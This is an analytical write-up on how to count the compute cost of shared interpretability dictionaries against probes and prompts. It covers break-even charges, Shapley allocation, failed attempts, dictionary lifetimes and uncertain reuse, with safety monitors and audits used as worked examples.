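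Kapoor and colleagues tested the trade-off on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require information from several documents. They started with DSPy, a tool that improves an agent's accuracy by adding worked examples to its prompt. The model has to read these examples again for every question, so Kapoor and colleagues did extra tuning to find prompts that were both accurate and short. Compared with DSPy's default settings, this cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy.

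With either model, the fixed cost of the extra tuning was 1,350 times the saving per task, so the tuning paid for itself after 1,350 tasks. Someone with 200 questions to answer would therefore spend less with the default settings, while for someone with a million, the tuning would use up only about 0.1% of the total saving. Kapoor and colleagues didn't need to decide how much of the tuning cost to charge to each question.

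*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger investment of the same kind. The team trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to do machine-learning engineering, including editing code, running experiments and improving the results. After training on nine tasks, it performed about as well as agents built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, with much less computation. The larger models need only a prompt, so they correspond to the cheap baseline. The break-even number of runs is the cost of training the small model divided by the saving on each run.

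Two features of the work affect that number. First, Liu and colleagues reduced the fixed cost by having the agent practise single steps from attempts that another model had already made. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would have to complete whole attempts at a task, each of which can take hours. Second, they tested the agent on ten tasks it had not trained on. Good results there matter for cost as well as performance, because an agent that worked only on its nine training tasks would have far fewer runs over which to spread the cost of training. The cost of training a dictionary is likewise easier to justify if the dictionary works for uses that nobody had in mind when training it.

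### Matching the cost to the decision

Berg and Weisman (1991), in *Incremental Costs for Incremental Decisions in Telecommunications*, cite a review which found that no single measure of marginal cost suits every purpose. One of their examples shows why. A new telephone line needs $6 of switching equipment and $6 of cables. Six households value a line at $35, $16, $10, $8, $7 and $3.

If the company has yet to lay the cables, a line costs $12, and only the first two households value it enough to justify the expense. If the cables already exist and are idle, connecting another household costs only $6, so five households should have a line. Refusing the three that value a line at between $6 and $12 would save $18 in switching but lose service worth $25 to them. The company should therefore use $12 when deciding whether to lay cables for a household, and $6 when deciding whether to connect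 one to idle cables.

A laboratory deciding whether to build a dictionary should compare totals, counting only the compute it can still avoid using. Before training begins, it should build stage 1 at most. If it has already built stages 1 and 2, perhaps because it expected more audits, it should also build stage 3, because the transcoders take 600 GPU-hours and save 750 on D. Building stage 2 was a mistake, but that is no reason to stop, because the laboratory can't get that compute back.

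For a dictionary that already exists, the laboratory needs only each use's own cost and baseline cost. Adding a share of the training cost could lead it to choose the wrong use. Panzar (2012), in *Costs for Better Management Decisions*, shows this for the United States Postal Service, where some people had proposed spreading all costs over products. A letter carrier must travel the whole route however much post there is, so a new service doesn't add to that cost. Panzar argues that the Postal Service should compare the revenue a new service adds with the cost it adds, and that spreading the remaining costs over products can make it choose the less profitable of two services.

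The same thing can happen with the dictionary. Suppose all three stages exist, but the staff have time to move only one use to the dictionary, either the monitor or the audit for hidden objectives. The monitor would save 35 GPU-hours and the audit 750. After Shapley charges, the monitor shows a gain of 5 and the audit a loss of 120, so the staff would choose the monitor and save 715 fewer GPU-hours than they could have. Some managers might defend the charges as a safety margin against poor projects. Panzar answers that a fixed minimum saving is a better hurdle if each project takes about the same amount of management's time.

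Unlike comparing programmes, billing the teams that use a dictionary requires somebody to divide its cost. A laboratory can avoid this by paying centrally, as Google did for Gemma Scope. If it sends bills, the core limits what it can reasonably charge, and the teams have to agree on a rule within those limits, preferably before they know whom it favours. Berg and Weisman mention a proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission, the American telephone regulator, that ran for about 30 years without settling on a costing method. They suggest an experiment in which every company at a hearing submits a method, then draws one blindly and has to use it. They suspect that the submissions would be remarkably similar.

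| Decision | Costs to compare | Does anyone have to divide the shared cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build a dictionary | Total cost of each plan | No |
| Whether to use an existing one | Own cost and baseline cost | No |
| Whom to bill | Charges that add up to the shared cost | Yes, unless a sponsor pays |
| What a paper may claim | Shared, own and baseline costs, and the number of uses | Only for a claim about one use's share |

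Without dividing up the compute used to train the dictionary, a paper can report that the monitor takes 5 GPU-hours with an existing dictionary and 40 with a probe, that a laboratory training a dictionary for this monitor alone would need 125, and that the dictionary takes less total compute than probes once there are four such monitors. It can't report a single GPU-hour figure for the monitor's use of a shared dictionary without naming the rule that produced it.

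The right unit for comparing costs also depends on who is comparing. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know why one model does better than another, from developers, who want to know which to buy. Researchers can reasonably hold compute constant, because prices change and differ between suppliers. Developers need prices, and other measures can mislead them. In June 2024, one supplier charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models looked equally expensive in a comparison by Mixtral's developer, which counted the parameters each uses at a time. A paper that reports GPU-hours for the shared tool and for each use lets developers apply their own prices.

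### A reader with one task

Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests may want a single number for the dictionary. Their circumstances usually determine that number, without a rule for dividing the cost. If they can download a suitable dictionary for free, using it takes 5 GPU-hours, which is less than the probe takes. If they would have to train one for this task alone, the total is 125 GPU-hours, which is more than the probe takes.

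The choice is difficult for a reader who would share the cost of a new dictionary with other teams. The most useful number is then the break-even charge of 35 GPU-hours, because it is the same under every rule for dividing the cost. The reader should join if their charge would be lower and use the probe if it would be higher. If the steering team proposes building stage 1 together, any charge between 30 and 35 GPU-hours for the monitor leaves both teams better off than with their baselines, and they can negotiate the exact amount.

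## Which shared inputs and which uses should count

The break-even charge is the same under every rule for dividing the dictionary's cost, but it still depends on what counts towards the baseline. Probes and prompts also rely on earlier work, and including that work can change the result. The list of uses can also be disputed, because adding uses usually reduces each one's share of the dictionary's cost.

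### When the baseline has shared inputs too

Suppose a use draws on other shared inputs besides the dictionary, such as labelled examples. Let z_D be the part of their cost that falls on the dictionary method and z_B the part that falls on the baseline. The dictionary wins if

charge_i < (baseline_i − own_i) + (z_B − z_D)

Only the difference between the amounts an input adds to the two methods' totals affects the comparison. Suppose the harmful-request monitor (A) needs a labelled dataset that takes 60 GPU-hours to produce, which the running example left out. If the dictionary method and the probe both need it, the break-even charge stays at 35. If only the probe needs it, the break-even charge rises to 95, and the dictionary wins even when charged 70.6, its share in proportion to stand-alone cost. If only the dictionary method needs it, the break-even charge is −25, and the dictionary loses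 even when charged nothing.

Labels can fall into either of the first two cases. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same labelled examples to choose features and to train probes, so the cost of the labels cancels. Wu and colleagues picked features by their public labels, so only the baseline had the cost of labelled examples, but the features were much worse at detection.

### Activations in the high-stakes probe study

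Activations are the input that matters most for probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to flag high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answers could lead to significant harm. They used about 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o and activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. On six other datasets, including medical dialogues and red-teaming prompts, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a 1% false alarm rate, the chosen probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%.

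The probe's main advantage is that it uses little compute, which McKenzie and colleagues estimate at about a millionth of what a comparable language model uses. They assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the users, so its activations are available "at no additional computational cost." The table compares their figures with the compute needed if someone had to run the model up to layer 31 just to get the activations, which takes about 31/80 of a full pass.

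| Monitor | Operations per token, activations free | Operations per token, activations counted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16,384 | 54 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 16 billion |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 140 billion |

The probe needs about a millionth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter monitor if we leave out the compute for producing activations, and more than three times as much as the monitor if we include it. The first column is right for a monitor that runs while the model serves users, and the second for a team that screens an archive of old conversations whose activations nobody saved.

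The same input makes no difference between a probe and a dictionary, since both read the activations of the same model. An encoder with 131,072 features would take about 2.1 billion operations per token on this model. The gap between the two methods is therefore about 2.1 billion operations, whether or not the activations count. The ratio does change, from 131,072 to 1.04, so a paper that reports only "times cheaper" can give either impression. (A classifier that reads 16 features can often skip the rest of the encoder, which makes the gap much smaller.)

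McKenzie and colleagues count only the cost of running the monitors and leave out training, which they report separately. Training a probe took up to two hours on one A100 once the activations were stored, and fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model took about three hours on an H100. Generating the synthetic dataset took about three hours of parallel requests to GPT-4o. The whole project cost about $7,000 in compute, including failed experiments and debugging. Two A100 hours would cost less than $6 even at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. A probe could therefore be counted as costing under $6, or about $7,000 if the whole project is charged to it, although much of the larger sum went on the rival methods.

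Probes for production can need far more preparation. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results. They instead designed probes that handle long prompts after training on short ones, tried many random starting points, and used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better designs. A classifier built on dictionary features would also have to handle long prompts, so part of this cost would cancel out in the comparison. The designs are also reusable, so charging the entire search to the first monitor is the same choice as charging the entire dictionary to its first use.

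### Inputs that would exist anyway

Prompting has the largest hidden input, which is instruction fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues suggest that prompting steers models well because developers have fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Critics who object to leaving out the cost of dictionaries could fairly object to leaving out the cost of this fine-tuning too.

One answer is to apply the incremental test to all the safety uses as a group. If the laboratory dropped them all, it would still tune its model to follow instructions, because its customers want that, but it would not train the dictionary.

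| Shared input | What the laboratory saves by dropping all safety uses | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from serving users | Nothing | Probes, vectors and dictionaries |
| Activations computed for an audit | All of their cost | Any method that reads them |
| Instruction tuning of a commercial model | Nothing | Prompts, and the models that label features |
| Labelled examples for a safety task | All of their cost | Probes, vectors, and dictionary methods that choose features from examples |
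| Feature dictionary | All 1,200 GPU-hours | Dictionary methods only |

This justifies treating the dictionary and the tuning differently, but only for someone who charges incremental costs throughout. A researcher who charges the dictionary by the Shapley value should do the same for the tuning. Suppose the tuning took 10,000 GPU-hours and was needed by 99 commercial applications and by the prompt in the dataset audit (C). Each of the 100 uses would then be charged 100 GPU-hours. The audit's break-even charge would rise from 280 to 380, so the dictionary would beat the prompt there even under equal shares, which charge it 300. With 999 other applications, the prompt's share of the tuning would be only 10, the break-even charge would be 290, and the prompt would again beat the dictionary under equal shares.

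Both calculations assume that only the prompt needs the tuning, but a tuned model also writes the labels for the dictionary's features, so some of the tuning cost would count toward the dictionary. For steering (B), the tuning cost cancels if both methods act on the same chat model.

Bought services are simpler because their price normally includes something towards the seller's fixed costs. McKenzie and colleagues paid OpenAI for the examples that GPT-4o wrote, so adding a further share of the cost of training GPT-4o would risk counting it twice.

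### Counting uses before or after the event

The list of uses also changes over time. Suppose the laboratory finishes its four uses, publishes the Shapley charges, and a year later runs a second audit for hidden objectives (D) on the same model. More uses now share the stages, so every charge falls.

| | A | B | C | First D | Second D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Charge with four uses | 30 | 30 | 270 | 870 | – |
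| Charge with five uses | 24 | 24 | 184 | 484 | 484 |
| *Break-even charge* | *35* | *90* | *280* | *750* | *750* |

When the paper came out, the dictionary compared unfavorably with the baseline on the first audit. A year later it compares favorably because more uses share its compute, although nobody has rerun anything. A count made in hindsight is a fair record of how the compute was eventually shared, but the people who had to decide didn't have it. For their decision, the relevant uses are the ones they could have forecast, allowing for the chance that some would fail.

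Failed attempts are awkward because a list made afterwards can easily omit them. Suppose the steering team searches the dictionary, finds no feature that reduces sycophancy, and goes back to its difference-in-means vector. An accountant might say that the failed use needed no dictionary, which makes it a null player with a Shapley charge of zero. The other three uses are then charged 40, 280 and 880. The monitor now loses to its probe and the dataset audit only breaks even, so the dictionary doesn't beat the baseline in any use. If the failed attempt stays on the list, the charges are the original ones and the dictionary beats the baseline in both A and C.

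One reason to keep it on the list is that the team needed stage 1 to find out that steering wouldn't work. But the lower charges for A and C can be misleading. The laboratory has spent 10 GPU-hours on the attempt and another 100 on the vector, so the full programme now uses 145 GPU-hours more than the baselines instead of 45, whichever uses are on the list.

A planner can allow for failure directly. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the team runs the baseline whenever it fails, the expected saving before any charge for the dictionary is

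p · baseline_i − own_i

For steering, this is 90 GPU-hours if success is certain and 40 if the chance of success is 50%. Below 10%, the attempt isn't worth making even if the dictionary adds no GPU-hours. The formula assumes that the team can recognise a failure, which is easier for steering than for an audit that finds nothing.

Failed attempts at baselines should be treated the same way as failed attempts at dictionaries. McKenzie and colleagues' $7,000 includes failed runs, and they say debugging was most expensive for the fine-tuned language models. A comparison that includes the cost of every failed attempt at a dictionary, but only the final training run for a probe, would be biased towards the probe.

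### Uses by people outside the laboratory

Whether outside uses of an open collection like Gemma Scope should count depends on whose compute the comparison is about.

Suppose ten outside teams build monitors like A from stage 1. Fourteen uses then share that stage, and the Shapley value assigns 8.6 GPU-hours to each. The laboratory's own monitor appears to need much less compute, 8.6 GPU-hours instead of 30. But the outside teams don't actually supply the 86 GPU-hours assigned to them, so the laboratory must still supply all 1,200. A laboratory concerned with its own budget should therefore leave the outside uses out, unless it values those teams' work for other reasons. A public funder should include those uses, counting the compute they actually save.

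Even then, the outside uses may not justify the whole dictionary. The ten monitors would save 350 GPU-hours in total, turning the full programme's loss of 45 into a gain of 305. But they would save just as much if the laboratory had built only stage 1, so the smaller plan is still 50 GPU-hours better. Outside uses can justify the later stages only if they need them, and one audit like D would be enough.

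Outsiders also need access to the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary of 2.1 million features for the base model of GPT-4o and applies it to several later versions of the model. People without access to GPT-4o's activations couldn't use such a dictionary even if they had the files, so most uses of a closed model's dictionary are inside the company that owns the model.

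Some uses of an open dictionary also shouldn't count as reasons to build it. Wu, Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues used Gemma Scope mainly to test whether dictionaries beat simpler methods. Those tests may have been valuable research, but nobody would have needed them without dictionaries, and they didn't replace a more expensive way of doing some other task.

### When nobody knows the concept in advance

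The break-even charge requires a baseline, but a discovery task may seem to have none because a probe needs a known concept. If the baseline's cost is treated as infinite, the dictionary costs less than the baseline at any charge, and a rule based on benefit would assign the dictionary's entire cost to the discovery task.

The planners of American dams met the same difficulty and capped each purpose's benefit at the cost of the cheapest alternative. The benefit also can't exceed what people would spend to get the answer, even if the alternative is expensive or missing. If the laboratory would spend at most 700 GPU-hours to learn whether its model has hidden objectives, the break-even charge for D is 700 − 50 = 650 GPU-hours, however many a long series of test conversations would take.

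Assuming that no cheap alternative exists is also risky. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built one called HARP. They stored 26 million activations from ordinary text, each with the words around it, and gave a language model tools for searching them. To describe a new activation, the model looks up similar ones, proposes a concept that their texts share, and averages some of those activations into a direction for that concept. It then subtracts the direction and searches again with the remainder, which makes weaker concepts easier to find.

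HARP did better than a Gemma Scope dictionary at naming the main concepts in Wikipedia passages and summaries of congressional bills. It covered more of the concepts that human annotators had listed, and its descriptions were more specific. This weakens Peng and colleagues' case that the advantage of dictionaries is in discovery. But the task was to name five concepts in one averaged activation, which is much easier than searching a whole dataset or model for something unexpected. The dictionary's score also depended partly on how another language model turned the dictionary's features into an answer.

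HARP needs no training, but it has a shared input of its own. Its database serves every task on the same model and layer. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, filling it takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, some 400 times fewer than the 1.9 × 10²⁰ estimated earlier for one late-layer dictionary. The database initially had too few legal texts to describe the bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi had to add some, and that cost arguably belongs to the one task that needed it. When both methods have a shared cost, the break-even number of uses becomes

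n* = (dictionary's shared cost − baseline's shared cost) / (baseline's cost per use − own cost)

A small database barely changes the numerator, so the result depends on the denominator. HARP incurs the cost of another language model search for each new question.

People may know what they fear but have no examples of it, a case that falls between a known concept and an unknown one. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors on safe inputs alone, using dictionary features, and flagged anything that looked unusual. One alternative that takes little compute is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average safe one, adjusted for how much safe activations vary.

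| Model | Better dictionary detector (AUROC) | Mahalanobis distance | Linear probe trained on unsafe examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

The dictionary has a clear lead on GPT-oss but almost none on Qwen3 or Gemma 4. So without labels, the strongest baseline can't be used, but another is often nearly as good as the dictionary and needs no dictionary training.

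### How long a dictionary lasts

The number of uses also depends on how long the dictionary stays useful, because developers replace their models often.

The smallest change is from a base model to its chat version. Lieberum and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model. The base-model dictionaries disturbed the chat model's predictions almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 2B, where inserting a base-model dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

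A dictionary can have low average loss and still represent poorly the one concept a safety team needs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base dictionaries with versions trained further on chats. Their losses were similar, but the base dictionary reconstructed the direction associated with refusing requests less accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, against 0.98 after the extra training. How well a base dictionary works also depends on depth. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a model that writes by filling in masked words, base dictionaries worked about as well as dedicated ones on the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer.

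Updating an existing dictionary can therefore take less compute than training a new one. McDougall and colleagues report that initializing the chat-model dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 from the base-model ones sped up training and made the old and new features directly comparable.

Larger changes are harder to repair. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026) followed two small models through five generations of further training, each on text that the previous generation had written. A second series, trained on the same amount of human text, served as a control. The original dictionaries fitted the models trained on generated text worse with each generation. In Gemma 2 2B, the fit worsened slightly in an early layer and greatly in a late one. Further training of the dictionaries closed nearly all of the gap in reconstruction.

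Good reconstruction did not always bring back useful features. In the other model, Pythia-160M, classifiers that read only one or a few features stayed worse than in the control series, while those that read all the features recovered. Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified, linear autoencoder. If the columns of W are its directions, it reconstructs x as WWᵀx. Rotating the directions among themselves by a matrix Q changes nothing in the result:

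(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

But each direction now points somewhere else, and its old label may no longer fit. A real dictionary's sparsity penalty makes such rotations less likely, and in Gemma the extra training mostly restored the few-feature classifiers. The experiment is also harsher than a normal update, because developers don't usually train only on a model's own output. It measures the damage beyond what ordinary further training causes, not how quickly a dictionary becomes outdated under routine updates.

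A more ambitious approach is to share one dictionary between different models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a common set of features on four models of about 1 billion parameters from different developers. These features explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. They could then attach another model without changing the features or their labels, and an instruction-tuned Llama model attached this way did as well as with its own dictionary. But each new model still needs its own encoder and decoder, as large as an ordinary autoencoder's, so the method saves more on labelling than on training. Ognev and colleagues tested only small models and English text, and only a minority of the automatic labels passed their threshold for clarity.

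Probes can similarly remain useful after the model they were trained on is replaced. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a way to translate the activations of several models into a common space, where one probe can work for all of them. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties, including toxicity and sycophancy, on four models and applied them unchanged to a fifth. The average AUROC was 0.959 on the new model and 0.966 on the original four. The method works only for models with compatible activations, and they excluded candidates that failed a preliminary test.

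The comparison depends on the lifetimes of both the dictionary and the probe. Suppose the laboratory needs one harmful-request monitor for each new version of its model. Training a probe takes 40 GPU-hours each time, while the dictionary takes 120 to build and 5 to use for each monitor. If every version needs a new dictionary, the laboratory spends 125 GPU-hours per version instead of 40. If updating the dictionary takes only 12, each later version takes 17, and after five versions the dictionary has taken 193 GPU-hours in total, against 200 for the probes. But if the laboratory can also update its probe for 10 GPU-hours, the probe takes less compute for every version. Updating the dictionary but retraining the probe from scratch therefore biases the comparison toward the dictionary.

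### An uncertain number of uses

A laboratory seldom knows how many uses a dictionary will have. Suppose building one takes 1,200 GPU-hours, each use then saves 200 GPU-hours, and 2 uses and 20 uses are equally likely.

| | 2 uses | 20 uses | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Charge per use | 600 | 60 | 330 |
| Saving from all uses | 400 | 4,000 | 2,200 |
| Saving minus shared cost | −800 | 2,800 | 1,000 |

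The average charge is 330 GPU-hours, which is more than the 200 that each use saves, so the dictionary looks like a bad investment. Dividing the shared cost by the average number of uses gives a very different figure:

1,200 / 11 = 109

This suggests that the laboratory should build the dictionary, and the last row of the table agrees, with an expected gain of 1,000 GPU-hours.

The two figures differ because the charge falls steeply over the first few uses and slowly after that. Going from 11 uses to 2 raises the charge by 491, while going from 11 to 20 lowers it by only 49. For any uncertain n, the average of 1,200/n is higher than 1,200 divided by the average of n, which is a case of Jensen's inequality.

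The average of 330 gives both outcomes the same weight, although one contains ten times as many uses. Weighting each charge by the number of uses that pay it gives

(2 × 600 + 20 × 60) / (2 + 20) = 109

So 330 is the average charge over many such dictionaries, and 109 is the average over all their uses. The decision to build should rest on 109, because the total saving is proportional to the number of uses. The 330 figure matters to a team that must agree in advance to cover an equal share of whatever the cost turns out to be, and that doesn't treat its own decision as evidence of how many others will join.

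A dictionary that nobody uses makes the difference extreme. If the possible numbers of uses were 0 and 22, the average would still be 11 and the expected gain still 1,000, but the average charge would be undefined. Such dictionaries are easy to overlook because papers about uses don't mention them.

### What data on reuse would settle

A laboratory that could find out beforehand which case it was in would build the tool only in the case with 20 uses. Its expected gain would rise from 1,000 to 1,400 GPU-hours, so a better forecast is worth up to 400 GPU-hours.

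Download counts would not show how much a shared dictionary is used, because one team may download the same file many times, or download it once and use it for ten tasks. Citations miss private work and most failures, and they include papers that only test the dictionary. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of downloaders, some months later, which layers they used, for what task, whether it worked, what they would have done otherwise and at what cost, and whether they still use the dictionary on a newer model.

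Rough answers would be enough, because two to four similar uses recover the dictionary's cost in the running example. If a typical layer's dictionary serves dozens of projects that would otherwise have paid for a baseline, the rule for dividing its cost will hardly matter for most of them. If it serves one or none, charging the full cost is about right, and the developer should train fewer dictionaries. With separate counts for each layer, the developer could also see which parts of a collection to leave out next time.
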